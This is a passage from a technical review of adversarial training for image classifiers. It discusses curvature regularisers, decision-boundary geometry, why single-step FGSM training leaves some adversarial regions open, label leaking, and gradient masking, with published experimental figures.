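Here z is the sign of the input gradient, scaled to length 1. The penalty is large when the gradient changes between the picture and a point a short way along the FGSM direction. Covering every direction would be too slow, but one is enough in practice because only a few eigenvalues are large and the gradient points roughly along the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue. Normally trained networks were fine-tuned with CURE for 20 passes through the training data, then attacked with 20-step PGD at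 8/255.

| Network and attack | Ordinary training | CURE | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, no attack | 94.9% | 81.2% | 79.4% |
| ResNet-18, PGD | 0.0% | 36.3% | 43.7% |
| WideResNet, no attack | 94.6% | 83.1% | 87.3% |
| WideResNet, PGD | 0.0% | 41.4% | 45.8% |

The robustness does not appear to come from gradient masking. On the WideResNet, a larger relative of ResNet-18, 100 steps of PGD lowered accuracy only from 41.4% to 41.1%, and a gradient-free attack was less effective than PGD. The curvature profile after CURE closely resembled the one after adversarial fine-tuning. On SVHN, with a budget of 12/255, CURE raised accuracy under 10-step PGD from 0.9% to 28.4%, compared with a published 33% for adversarial training.

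This is good evidence that keeping the gradient steady is enough to produce most of the robustness, but it does not prove that adversarial training works only this way. On ResNet-18, CURE falls 7.4 points short of adversarial training, which Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues attribute either to effects that curvature does not capture or to poorly chosen settings. The figures for adversarial training came from Mądry and colleagues, so the networks differed in more than the training method. CURE also does not isolate curvature completely, because a network can lower the penalty by making its whole loss surface shallower, which shrinks the gradient too.

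### Local linearity across the whole box

Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, measured linearity across the whole box of allowed perturbations. Their measure γ is the largest gap anywhere in the box between the true loss and the straight-line prediction made at the picture:

γ = max over δ with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of | L(x + δ) − L(x) − δ·∇L(x) |

In one experiment, CIFAR-10 networks were trained against perturbations of up to 8/255 with different numbers of PGD steps. The smoothness of the loss was estimated on the training images using γ, which is lower when the loss is smoother. γ fell to around 0.1 with four or more steps but was around 10 with one or two, so whether the loss becomes smooth depends on the attack used in training.

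A small γ also forces the gradient to be small on pictures that the network classifies confidently. Cross-entropy is never negative, and if a loss near zero changed linearly and steeply, a step against the gradient would take it below zero. The predicted drop for that step, ε‖g‖₁, is therefore at most L(x) + γ, so no perturbation in the box can raise the loss above 2(L(x) + γ).

If the clean loss is 0.05 and γ = 0.1, the loss stays below 0.3 everywhere in the box, so the correct class keeps a probability of at least 74% and no perturbation in the box can change the prediction. With γ = 10, the upper limit on the loss is about 20, which is too high to rule out misclassification. Qin and colleagues had to search for the largest gap with 50 gradient steps, so a small measured γ is strong evidence that the true γ is small, but not a guarantee.

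The local linearity regulariser (LLR) turns the measure into a training method. It searches for the perturbation where the straight-line prediction of the loss is worst, then penalises both the error there and the change in loss that the gradient predicts. The table compares LLR with the paper's own versions of the other methods on a wide residual network for CIFAR-10, again at 8/255. The strongest attack targets each wrong class in turn.

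| Training | No attack | 20-step attack | Strongest attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | 85.1% | 56.8% | 48.8% |
| CURE | 84.3% | 48.6% | 45.4% |
| LLR | 86.8% | 54.2% | 51.1% |

Adversarial training is ahead under the weaker attack, but it loses 8.0 points under the strongest one, while CURE and LLR lose about 3 each. Qin and colleagues suggest that adversarial training may still cause some gradient masking. CURE trails adversarial training by 8.2 points under the weaker attack but by only 3.4 under the strongest, which strengthens the case that smoothness causes much of the robustness.

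A second experiment, which penalised γ but not the gradient term and used two search steps, supports this more directly. The network still classified 44.5% of pictures correctly under the strongest attack tested, while adversarial training with two steps scored 0%. LLR also saves time. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, it needed two search steps where adversarial training used thirty, and training took 7 hours instead of 36. At a budget of 4/255, it reached 47.0% accuracy under attack, against 39.7% for adversarial training.

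A more recent method, ELLE, tests linearity without computing any extra gradients. According to *SORA* (2026), ELLE takes two random points in the box and a third on the line between them, then penalises the difference between the loss at the third point and the value given by linear interpolation between the losses at the other two.

### Smoother is not always more robust

Curvature does not explain everything, because reducing it does not always help. In *Low Curvature Activations Reduce Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, Singla, Singla and colleagues (2021) varied curvature by changing the activation function, the non-linear function each unit applies to its input. They trained ResNet-18 on 10-step PGD examples from CIFAR-10. Among the smooth activations, those with more curvature gave the input Hessian a larger top eigenvalue, as expected.

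However, final robust accuracy on test pictures differed little among the five activations, ranging from 47.2% to 49.3%. On training pictures, it was 92.3% with the most curved activation and 56.2% with the least curved. Higher curvature mainly let the network fit the attacks on pictures it had already seen. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, low curvature did raise final robust accuracy on test pictures, from 18.6% to 24.3%.

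Too little curvature can also reduce robustness. Yu, Su and Zhu (2026), in *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness*, tested a much wider range of activations and found that accuracy under AutoAttack peaked when the largest second derivative was between 4 and 10. They argue that networks with flatter activations can't represent complicated enough functions. They trained each setting only once. Their evidence on smoothness around images is also indirect, because the Hessian they measured describes how the loss changes with the weights rather than with the image.

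Durgule (2026), in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, compared two small networks trained with PGD on Fashion-MNIST, a set of grayscale images of clothing. One had a training budget of 0.1 and the other 0.2, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. He attacked both at 0.1 and computed the cosine between the gradients at successive attack steps, which is near 1 when the direction stays the same. The cosine at the first step averaged 0.758 for the first network and 0.198 for the second. Yet the second network was slightly more robust at 0.1, with 75.3% accuracy against 73.0%, and far more robust at 0.2, with 68.2% against 8.4%. A steady gradient direction is therefore a poor substitute for measuring robust accuracy.

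### The boundary itself

Most of this evidence concerns the loss, which can be curved even when the boundary is flat, as in logistic regression. Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, measured the boundary directly, as the surface where two classes have equal scores. They used 50 CIFAR-10 test images, with ten boundary points each, and networks with smooth activations so that second derivatives exist. The adversarial training limited perturbations to a Euclidean length of at most 0.5.

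Adversarial training made the boundary flatter, both between pairs of test pictures and close to individual ones. Smaller gradients cannot explain this, because multiplying all the scores by a constant can shrink the gradients without moving the boundary. The flattening was strongest near the pictures, and it was clearer in the directions that attacks find than in random ones.

Theory gives a reason to expect adversarial training to smooth the boundary. Suppose a two-class classifier can have a boundary of any shape, and a picture counts as an error if any allowed perturbation would make the classifier mislabel it. The extra errors come from correctly classified pictures within a distance ε of the boundary. For small ε, their share is roughly ε times the length of the boundary, with each stretch weighted by how much data lies there. A wiggly boundary is longer, so adversarial training penalises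 it more. *A mean curvature flow arising in adversarial training* (Bungert, Laux and Stinson, 2024) builds on an exact version of this relationship. It proves that a modified, repeated form of adversarial training moves the boundary by a weighted mean curvature flow, a process in which bulges shrink faster the more sharply they curve. *Adversarial Classification* (2020) had reached a similar result for small budgets, with the boundary also drifting towards places where data are sparse.

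This smoothing need not distort the classifier much. *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training* (Morris, Murray and Stinson, 2026) compares the ideal robust boundary with the one that makes the fewest errors on clean data. Under certain conditions on the data, the distance between them grows at most in proportion to ε if the clean boundary is smooth, and to √ε if it has corners. The theorems all assume that the trainer finds the true worst case, which FGSM does not. The version for finite datasets also needs a number of examples that grows exponentially with dimension, far more than any real image dataset contains.

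### How far the smoothing reaches

The perimeter penalty counts only the parts of the boundary where there are data, so it has no effect elsewhere. The practical methods (adversarial training, CURE and LLR) also constrain the network only in small neighbourhoods of the training pictures. At 8/255, the box around one CIFAR-10 picture spans about 6% of the range in each of 3,072 dimensions, so all 50,000 training boxes together fill less than one part in 10³⁶⁸⁸ of the space of possible pictures. Most of that space is meaningless noise, but nearly all new photographs also lie outside the boxes.

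Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues and Paiton and colleagues both measured the smoothness on test data, so some of it carries over to new pictures. But it protects only a small neighbourhood around each picture. The network that Paiton and colleagues trained on perturbations of Euclidean size up to 0.5 was about 65% accurate at that distance, 36% at twice the distance and 3% at four times.

Low average curvature doesn't rule out mislabelled inputs, even inside the budget. The curvature profiles are averages over 100 pictures, and a finite-difference step samples the gradient at only two points along a line. A narrow region with the wrong label can lie between those points or in an untested direction. The fine-tuned ResNet-18 was much smoother than the original, but under 20-step PGD at 4/255 it still mislabelled 43.1% of the test pictures.

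## Why can it correct some adversarial regions and leave others?

FGSM training corrects a classifier at the points the attack produces. Each point belongs to an adversarial region, a set of misclassified inputs close to a natural image. Correcting one point may remove the whole region and others like it, or fix almost nothing beyond the point itself, and the training loss can be equally low in both cases. The result depends on how widely the change in the network's weights affects its predictions on other inputs, and on what kind of weakness causes the region.

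### The patching argument

The box of allowed perturbations around a CIFAR-10 picture has 2³⁰⁷² corners, or about 10⁹²⁵, and FGSM picks one of them, so each update lowers the loss at the original picture and at a single corner. When the picture comes up again, the weights have changed and FGSM may pick a different corner, but 200 passes through the data still reach at most 200 corners. The training loss does not depend on the network's outputs elsewhere in the box. Training therefore patches the classifier at and near the points found, with no assurance about the rest of the box. Goodfellow and colleagues described their method in similar terms, as finding problem points and correcting the model at each one, and called it a partial fix.

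A defender must classify every point in the box correctly, because an attacker needs only one mislabelled point. Goodfellow and Papernot (2016), in *Breaking things is easy*, observed that most machine-learning algorithms fail dramatically against even a trivial adversary. In *Is attacking machine learning easier than defending it?* (2017), they compared the defences of the time to a game of whack-a-mole, because each closed some weaknesses and left others open. They also blamed a lack of theory. Finding an adversarial example means solving a non-convex optimisation problem, and without good tools for describing the solutions, it is very hard to prove that a defence has ruled them out. Proofs do exist for easy cases, and Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, mention several methods that guarantee robustness to small perturbations on MNIST.

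### An error that FGSM steps over

A toy example shows how an error can survive between the two points that training corrects. Suppose we move a picture along its FGSM direction and use a share t of the budget, so that t = 0 is the original picture and t = 1 is the FGSM example. Let the score of the correct class be

s(t) = 1 − 6t + 6t²

where a negative score means a wrong answer. The table compares this score with the straight-line prediction that FGSM relies on, and gives the logistic loss, log(1 + e⁻ˢ).

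| Share of ε used | Predicted score | True score | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.313 |
| 0.25 | −0.5 | −0.125 | 0.758 |
| 0.5 | −2 | −0.5 | 0.974 |
| 0.75 | −3.5 | −0.125 | 0.758 |
| 1 | −5 | 1 | 0.313 |

The slope at t = 0 is −6, so FGSM steps the full budget to t = 1, where the classifier is right. Yet every step between 21% and 79% of ε produces an error. With a budget of 8/255, only changes of two to six brightness levels fool the classifier. An iterative attack with steps of a quarter of the budget would succeed on its first step.

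Suppose that more training raises the score at both ends from 1 to 2. If the whole curve rises by 1, the lowest score becomes 0.5 and the errors disappear. If the curve instead changes to 2 − 10t + 10t², the halfway score is still −0.5 and errors remain. The training loss falls to 0.127 in both cases.

Real networks can take this shape. Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2021), in *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with FGSM examples at 8/255. Around the 13th pass through the data, its accuracy under FGSM jumped and its accuracy under PGD collapsed. They plotted slices of the input space with one axis along the FGSM perturbation. After the collapse, a new decision boundary crossed that axis, and small FGSM perturbations fooled the network more effectively than full-sized ones. *Stable and Efficient Adversarial Training through Local Linearization*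 (2022) also shows a distorted boundary in an FGSM-trained network. According to *Fast Adversarial Training with Adaptive Step Size* (2022), training with large single steps may lower the loss only near the edge of the box while the loss inside it rises.

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, had already noticed a related problem on ImageNet, where networks trained with a fixed ε became robust only at that value. They recommended drawing a new ε at random for each training example, and chose values between 0 and 16 brightness levels, with small ones more likely. Under a single-step attack at 2, 4, 8 and 16 levels, a network trained this way labelled between 73.5% and 74.5% of pictures correctly, compared with 27% to 31% for an ordinary network. Random values of ε would also expose the error in the toy example, because some training points would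 fall in the middle of the curve. However, they vary only the length of the perturbation and don't add variety to its direction.

### How far a correction spreads

A network has no separate setting for each input, a fact missing from the patching argument. Every update changes weights that the network also uses for other inputs, so correcting one point changes the scores at others.

We can calculate this effect exactly for a linear model with score w·x. An update that raises the score of a perturbed picture x + δ adds c(x + δ) to the weights, for some small c > 0. The score of any other input z then changes by c(x + δ)·z. This change is large and positive if z resembles the corrected picture, so the correction helps with similar pictures of the same class.

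The model's response to a different perturbation δ′ is w·δ′, and the update changes that response by c(x + δ)·δ′. If δ′ is perpendicular to both the picture x and the first perturbation δ, the change is zero, and the model remains as sensitive to δ′ as it was before.

A deep network approximately follows the same rule for small updates, with the gradient of the score with respect to the weights in place of the input:

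change in score at z ≈ c · ∇θs(x + δ) · ∇θs(z)

The product is large when the two scores depend on the same weights in the same way. A ReLU unit that outputs zero for either input adds nothing to the product through its own weights. A correction therefore tends to spread better between inputs that activate the same units than between inputs that activate different ones. If the product is negative, the correction makes the answer at z worse. The rule covers only one update. Over a whole training run, a flexible network also has more ways to fit the corrected points without changing its answers between them.

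In practice, corrections spread to inputs the network never trained on. Goodfellow and colleagues found that FGSM training on MNIST made the network much more robust on test digits. Kurakin and colleagues tried training with several single-step attacks, some of which raised the loss for the correct class while others lowered the loss for a chosen wrong class. Training on any one of them improved robustness to all the single-step attacks tested, but gave no real protection against iterative attacks.

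### How many adversarial directions remain

Tramèr and colleagues studied the ImageNet network that Kurakin and colleagues had trained on single-step examples. To measure how much room for attack remained around individual pictures, they took 500 that the network classified correctly and searched around each one for up to 100 mutually perpendicular perturbations that could each fool the network alone.

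A single perturbation can align fully with the input gradient g, as FGSM does, and raise the linearised loss by ε‖g‖₁. If k perturbations must be perpendicular to one another, they share that alignment, and the best construction raises the loss by ε‖g‖₁/√k per perturbation on average. With k = 100, this is a tenth of FGSM's predicted effect. An image with nearly 100 such adversarial directions is therefore very easy to fool.

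On the network with single-step training, using a budget of 10 or 16 brightness levels, the search found no adversarial directions aligned with the gradient for about 80% of the pictures, but 90 or more for most of the others. On an ordinary network of the same design, it found more than 50 for 30% of the pictures. Single-step training apparently removed every direction the search could find around most pictures but left a minority almost completely exposed.

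The 80% figure overstates the protection. The search follows the gradient at each picture, and single-step training can cause gradient masking, so the search may have missed adversarial directions for some of these pictures.

### Pockets, directions and features

How much one correction can achieve also depends on why the network mislabels the region. Szegedy and colleagues suggested that adversarial inputs form low-probability pockets and compared them to the rational numbers, which take up no length on the number line but lie arbitrarily close to every point. Adversarial inputs might likewise lie near virtually every picture and still be too rare to turn up in a test set. If the pockets are separate, training has to find and correct them one by one and could never finish.

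The comparison with rational numbers cannot be literally true. A network's scores change continuously with its input, so a picture it classifies correctly by a clear margin has a small ball of correctly classified inputs around it. The failure of random noise to find adversarial examples is only weak evidence that they lie in pockets. *How adversarial attacks can disrupt seemingly stable accurate classifiers* (2023) analyses a simple model with data in two high-dimensional spheres. Most data points lie close to the decision surface, but a random perturbation very rarely moves one across it, even if the perturbation is 50 times as long as the distance between the spheres' centres.

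Goodfellow and colleagues, including Szegedy, rejected the pocket theory a year after Szegedy and others proposed it. They moved an image of a handwritten 4 along its FGSM direction and plotted the ten class scores. The scores followed a few long straight lines, and the wrong answer persisted over a wide range of step sizes. They concluded that the direction of a perturbation matters more than the exact point it reaches. Any perturbation that points roughly along the gradient fools the model if it is large enough, so adversarial regions are broad.

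This also helps explain why different models make the same mistakes, since models trained on the same task learn similar weights. Goodfellow and colleagues altered digits to fool a deep network. When that network and a linear classifier both misread an altered digit, they chose the same wrong class 84.6% of the time.

If regions are this broad, one correction can help against many perturbations, because a gentler slope along one direction weakens every perturbation that relies on it. However, the plot came from a normally trained network. FGSM training can lower its loss by bending the straight lines, as in the toy example, so the regions that remain may be much narrower.

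Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, proposed that adversarial examples arise from the data. They define a feature as any function that turns an input into a number. With two classes labelled +1 and −1, a feature f is useful if y·f(x) is positive on average, meaning it tends to agree with the label. It is robust if that average stays positive when an attacker perturbs every input in the worst allowed way. Ordinary training rewards any useful feature, including patterns that people can't see and that a small perturbation can reverse.

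They tested this with an experiment on deliberately mislabelled pictures:

1. Take a training picture, for example of a frog, and choose a target class, such as ship.
2. Perturb the picture slightly until an ordinary network labels it "ship".
3. Store it with the label "ship", though people still see a frog.
4. Train a new network only on pictures made this way, then test it on unaltered pictures with their true labels.

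In one version, they chose the target class at random, so the visible content was almost useless for predicting the new label. In the other, the original class determined the target. For example, all frog images might be labeled "ship", and a network that learned from the visible content would then label real frogs "ship". Restricted ImageNet, the second dataset in the table, is a version of ImageNet with a few broad classes.

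| Training pictures | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original, true labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed, random target | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed, target set by original class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The new networks scored far above the 10% that guessing would get on CIFAR-10, so the perturbations must have contained patterns that help identify ships. A little visible information about the target could leak into the random version, but this cannot explain the last row, where the visible content points to the wrong answer. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* and got 62.0% and 33.4%.

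On this account, the network learns to rely less on the feature that an attack exploits, so the correction spreads to every picture that an attacker could alter through that feature. Training can also lower accuracy on clean pictures, because the feature was useful for classifying them.

Ilyas and colleagues accepted that fragile features are not the only cause of adversarial examples. Preetum Nakkiran had built adversarial examples that fooled one network but not others trained in the same way. When Crawford and colleagues repeated the mislabelling experiment with examples of this kind, which they call bugs, accuracy fell to 11.3% and 7.8%, so the perturbations contained almost nothing useful about the target class. After the random flips, crops, rotations and colour changes used in training, 85.7% of bugs went back to their original label, compared with 4.5% of ordinary PGD examples. The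 loss also curved more sharply around bugs, so of the examples in this research, they most resemble the pockets described in 2013.

To see which kind an attack finds, Crawford and colleagues trained four more copies of each network from different random starts. They then measured how much a perturbation changed the copies' average output. A score of 0 means no change, and 1 is the typical difference between clean pictures of the two classes. The table shows the share of successful PGD attacks on CIFAR-10 that scored below 0.1, and were therefore mostly bugs.

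| Network | Budget | Accuracy under attack | Successful attacks scoring below 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3/255 | 3.7% | 39.6% |
| Ordinary | 8/255 | 0.7% | 0.2% |
| Adversarially trained | 8/255 | 61.6% | 36.6% |
| Adversarially trained | 32/255 | 1.4% | 3.5% |

Attacks on both networks relied mainly on features once the budget was large enough. Adversarial training raised the average perturbation needed to change those features from about 3 brightness levels to 13. Attacks with a budget of 8/255 therefore could not change many fragile features, and more than a third of those that still worked exploited quirks of the individual network. The 0.1 cut-off between bugs and features is somewhat arbitrary, since Crawford and colleagues expect the two to form a continuum.

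Superposition, the packing of many features into fewer dimensions, could explain how small changes reverse a feature. An attacker slightly activates many unrelated features that overlap with the target, and the interference from these overlaps adds up. In the toy models of Gorton and Lewis, this interference was about twice as strong in ordinary networks as in adversarially trained ones, although the pattern of overlaps was very similar. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) shows that superposition alone can make a network vulnerable, but it does not rule out other causes.

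### Rare errors on high-dimensional spheres

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) showed in *Adversarial Spheres* that geometry alone can put an error near almost every input, whatever the model. Their task is to tell whether a point lies on a sphere of radius 1 or on a sphere of radius 1.3 with the same centre. They trained a network with two hidden layers on 50 million points from 500-dimensional spheres, and it made no errors on 10 million random test points from each sphere. PGD, restricted to the sphere's surface, still found errors, which on the inner sphere were on average only 0.18 from a random point. For comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points were 1.25 apart.

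Their theorem limits how far away the errors can be. If a model classifies a share p of the inner sphere correctly, where p is at least one half but less than 1, the average distance from a random point to the nearest error is at most of the order of

Φ⁻¹(p) / √n

Here n is the number of dimensions, and Φ⁻¹(p) is the point, in standard deviations from the mean, below which a share p of a normal distribution lies. For n = 500, the formula gives a distance of about 0.10 at 99% accuracy and 0.21 at one error in a million, so reducing the errors ten-thousandfold only about doubles the distance.

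For a given error rate on a sphere, the errors are farthest from other points, on average, when they form a single round cap. In high dimensions, nearly all of a sphere's surface lies close to its equator, so even a cap covering 1% of the surface extends almost to the equator and comes close to most points. *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (2018) uses similar geometry to show that almost every point on a high-dimensional sphere is close to any set that is not too small.

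On this dataset, training can make the model much more robust only by making the total set of errors far smaller, not by moving errors from one place to another. The theorem assumes that points are spread evenly over a sphere, that Euclidean length measures perturbations, and that the model makes some errors on the sphere itself, so it does not apply to a model with no errors. Gilmer and colleagues found such a model using a simple network suited to the problem and unlimited training data, but the same network had adversarial examples when trained on only a million points. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) also constructs a nearly perfect robust classifier for the spheres, using a feature computed from the distances between data points.

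Images are not spread evenly over a sphere. MNIST digits vary much more in some directions than in others, which leaves more room to keep errors away from typical digits. Gilmer and colleagues constructed a hypothetical set of errors that covered 1% of the digits but lay at an average distance of 6.59 from them. An ordinary network they trained had a lower test error, 0.7%, but its errors were only 1.3 away on average. Test error alone therefore does not explain why the network's adversarial examples are so close. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) also concludes that the sphere theorem probably cannot explain practical adversarial examples by itself.

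## Why do models trained on single-step attacks fail against other attacks?

A network's weights determine both how it labels a perturbed image and which perturbation a gradient-based attack chooses. Training on a single-step attack can therefore lower the loss either by making the network robust or by weakening the attack. The attack weakens when the network's gradient stops pointing towards inputs that would fool it. Experiments on ImageNet in 2016 and 2017 showed that much of the apparent robustness came from a weaker attack.

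### One step and twenty steps on ImageNet

Kurakin and colleagues trained Inception v3, a large image classifier, to sort ImageNet photographs into 1,000 classes. They replaced half the images in each batch of 32 with adversarial versions computed from the model's current weights. Each adversarial image counted 0.3 times as much in the loss as a clean one.

Their main experiments used a relative of FGSM, the single-step least-likely-class attack, or Step-LL. FGSM pushes an image away from its correct label. Step-LL pushes it towards y_LL, the class to which the network gives the lowest probability:

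x_adv = x − ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y_LL))

The minus sign lowers the loss for y_LL, which makes that class more probable. With a budget of 16 brightness levels, the iterative version takes 20 steps of one level each. The table gives top-1 accuracy, the share of images for which the network's top prediction is correct. The figures for iterative attacks were measured slightly earlier in training.

| Attack | ε (brightness levels) | Ordinary training | Step-LL training |
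|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 78.4% | 77.6% |
| Step-LL | 16 | 29.5% | 73.9% |
| Iterative least-likely-class | 2 | 23.3% | 29.1% |
| Iterative least-likely-class | 4 | 5.5% | 7.5% |
| Iterative least-likely-class | 16 | 0.7% | 1.5% |
| Basic iterative method | 16 | 25.9% | 23.2% |

The adversarially trained network was almost as accurate against the attack used in training as on clean images. Against the iterative version of that attack, it was barely more accurate than an ordinary network, and against the basic iterative method, which pushes the prediction away from the correct label, it was slightly less accurate than one.

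Kurakin and colleagues also tried training on iterative examples. This took a lot of computation, gave no robustness and lowered accuracy on clean images. They suspected the networks were too small. When they doubled the number of filters in each layer, accuracy under single-step attacks rose close to the accuracy on clean images, but no network they trained came close to that level under iterative attacks.

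Kurakin and colleagues concluded that the adversarially trained network still had some indirect protection against black-box attacks, because the iterative attacks that defeated it transferred poorly between models. Of the FGSM examples that fooled one Inception v3, 56% also fooled a second copy trained from a different random start, compared with only 13% of iterative least-likely-class examples.

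### Label leaking

When Kurakin and colleagues trained and tested a network with FGSM instead of Step-LL, it was more accurate on attacked images than on clean ones. It labelled 76.6% of clean images correctly, compared with 86.2% when the attack could change each pixel by up to 2 brightness levels and 88.7% when it could change each by up to 8. With Step-LL for both training and testing, accuracy was 77.3% on clean images and between 72.0% and 73.4% on attacked ones.

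Kurakin et al. found that models trained on FGSM examples can classify those examples more accurately than clean images, an effect they call label leaking. FGSM uses the correct label to compute the perturbation, so the perturbation carries information about the label. Kurakin et al. believe a single step changes the image so simply and predictably that the network can learn to recognise the change and infer the label from it. Networks can learn a similar shortcut from a fixed set of adversarial examples, but these examples were generated during training from the network's current weights.

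Label leaking disappeared with single-step attacks that do not use the correct label. It also disappeared with iterative attacks, presumably because their perturbations vary more. Kurakin and colleagues then tested the FGSM-trained MNIST network from 2014 and found that it leaked labels too. Leaking was most common at a perturbation budget of ε = 0.3, where it affected only 79 of the 10,000 test digits. Nobody had noticed because the attack caused far more errors than that.

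Kurakin and colleagues therefore advise against measuring robustness with FGSM examples computed from the correct label. A tester can use the network's top prediction instead. Training on examples computed from the top prediction works poorly, however. Against FGSM with a perturbation of 16 brightness levels, a network trained this way was 40.0% accurate, compared with 36.7% for one without adversarial training. Accuracy was 72.2% after training with Step-LL and 72.5% after training on images pushed towards a random class, so the researchers recommend these two methods for training.

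Generating training examples without using the correct label doesn't always prevent label leaking. In *Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding*, Na, Ko and Mukhopadhyay (2017) trained a 110-layer network on CIFAR-10 using only Step-LL examples. It was 92.3% accurate on clean images. Under FGSM, its accuracy rose from 86.0% with perturbations of 2 brightness levels to 95.2% with perturbations of 16, so it classified the more heavily perturbed images better. Under iterative FGSM, its accuracy was 59.4% at 2 levels and 9.2% at 4.

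Na and colleagues examined whether the shape of the loss could explain this failure. In a 20-layer network trained the same way, they compared the gradient at a clean image with the gradient at points along the FGSM direction. At distances of about 1 to 3 brightness levels, the two were slightly negatively correlated on average. Where the correlation is negative, moving farther in the FGSM direction tends to lower the loss, as in the second half of the earlier toy example. A network with such a loss can score well on FGSM examples without recognising any pattern in them. The correlation varied a lot between images, so they offer this only as a possible cause.

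### Two minima of the same objective

Tramèr and colleagues gave a more general account of what single-step training can produce. It minimises the average of L(θ, x_FGSM, y), where x_FGSM is the image after the attack. If the network is flexible enough, this objective has at least two very different global minima:

- At a robust minimum, L(θ, x_FGSM, y) ≈ max L(θ, x + δ, y) ≈ 0, where the maximum covers every perturbation δ in the box. No allowed perturbation gives a high loss.
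- At a degenerate minimum, L(θ, x_FGSM, y) ≪ max L(θ, x + δ, y). The loss curves so much that FGSM's straight-line approximation fails, and the attack misses the perturbations that would do the most damage.

The training loss is equally low whether the model has become robust or the single-step attack has become weak. Each update treats the perturbed image as fixed, so it doesn't directly optimize for a weaker attack. But an update that corrects the model's prediction on this image by curving the loss surface around it also changes the gradient used for the next attack. If that attack is weaker, the training loss stays low, so later updates do little to reverse the change.

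Tramèr and colleagues compare the degenerate minimum to reward hacking, in which a system does well on its formal objective through behaviour its designers did not intend.

### Evidence that the attack had become weak

Tramèr and colleagues examined Kurakin and colleagues' Inception v3 network to find out which minimum its training had approached. On 1,000 random test images, they compared Step-LL with an iterative attack, which they used to approximate the unknown worst case.

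| Measurement | Ordinary Inception v3 | Inception v3 after Step-LL training |
|---|---|---|
| Loss from Step-LL, as a share of the loss from the iterative attack | 19% | 7% |
| Cosine between the two attacks' perturbations | 0.13 | 0.02 |
| Average size of the input gradient | 0.10 | 0.17 |

If the loss were linear, the single-step attack would match the iterative one, and the share would be 100%. The share was already far below that for the ordinary network, and adversarial training cut it by more than half. The true shares may be even lower, because the iterative attack may have missed the worst perturbation too. After adversarial training, the two attacks' perturbations were almost perpendicular.

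The last row shows that the gradient had grown, which rules out the simpler explanation that the loss had become too flat near the images to give the attack a useful gradient. Slices through the loss surface showed sharp curvature close to the image, so the gradient there was a poor predictor of the loss farther away. The network learned this gradient masking during training.

The share also fell in Inception ResNet v2, a larger network, from 17% to 8%. On MNIST with FGSM, it fell from between 17% and 49% before adversarial training to between 0% and 16% after, across four network designs. The highest figure in each range came from a design that remained very close to linear. In the MNIST experiments, Tramèr and colleagues replaced the correct label with the network's own prediction to prevent label leaking, so gradient masking does not depend on leaked labels.

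The weakened perturbations were also less effective on other networks. Examples computed on an ordinary Inception v3 caused an error rate of 39.2% in an ordinary Inception v4, while examples computed on the Step-LL-trained v3 caused 31.1%. Training had therefore made the network's gradient produce less effective perturbations, as well as making the network more resistant to the usual ones.

### A random step before the gradient

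If the misleading curvature lies close to the image, an attacker can move away from the image before computing the gradient. Tramèr and colleagues built this idea into a single-step attack called R+Step-LL:

1. Move every pixel up or down by α, choosing the direction at random. Call the result x′.
2. Compute the gradient at x′ instead of at x.
3. Spend the rest of the budget on an ordinary Step-LL step: x_adv = x′ − (ε − α) · sign(∇L(θ, x′, y_LL)).

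They set α to half of ε. The attack still computes only one gradient, and the perturbation stays within the budget.

On a linear loss, the random step would make the attack weaker. With α = ε/2, a pixel moves by the full ε if the two steps have the same direction and returns to its original value if they have opposite directions. About half the pixels are unchanged, so the attack would have only about half the effect of a full step. Any improvement must therefore come from a better gradient. The table gives top-1 error rates at 16 brightness levels.

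| Attack | Gradients computed | Ordinary Inception v3 | Step-LL-trained Inception v3 | Step-LL-trained Inception ResNet v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step-LL | 1 | 69.6% | 26.6% | 21.4% |
| R+Step-LL | 1 | 80.0% | 64.8% | 37.5% |
| Iterative, 2 steps | 2 | 86.3% | 58.3% | 41.6% |

The trained Inception v3 mislabels 22.0% of clean images, so the attack it had trained on raised the error by fewer than five percentage points. Adding the random step raised the error to 64.8%. The step also strengthened the attack on every ordinary network tested, which suggests that the loss is generally less smooth near natural images than a short distance away.

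Against the trained Inception v3, a random first step worked better than one that followed the gradient. R+Step-LL, which starts with a random step, fooled the network more often than the two-step attack, which follows the gradient at the image and then recomputes it for the second step. Against the trained Inception ResNet v2, the two-step attack was slightly stronger.

A low error on the training attack can be misleading. Tramèr and colleagues trained one MNIST design on FGSM examples with and without input dropout, which randomly removes some input pixels during training. Without dropout, the error was 4.3% under FGSM but 40.6% when the attack had a random start. With dropout, the errors were 11.6% and 11.1%. Dropout probably helped against the random-start attack by making the training perturbations more varied. The benefit was small for the other designs, and earlier research had found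 that input dropout lowers accuracy considerably on ImageNet.

### Examples transferred from other networks

An attacker can also avoid a model's misleading gradient by using another network's gradient instead. Tramèr and colleagues computed Step-LL examples on several networks and tested them on the Step-LL-trained Inception v3. The trained model's error was 26.6% on its own examples, 35.6% on examples from an ordinary Inception v3 and 36.3% on examples from Inception v4. The FGSM-trained MNIST network from 2014 had also shown slightly higher error on another network's examples than on its own.

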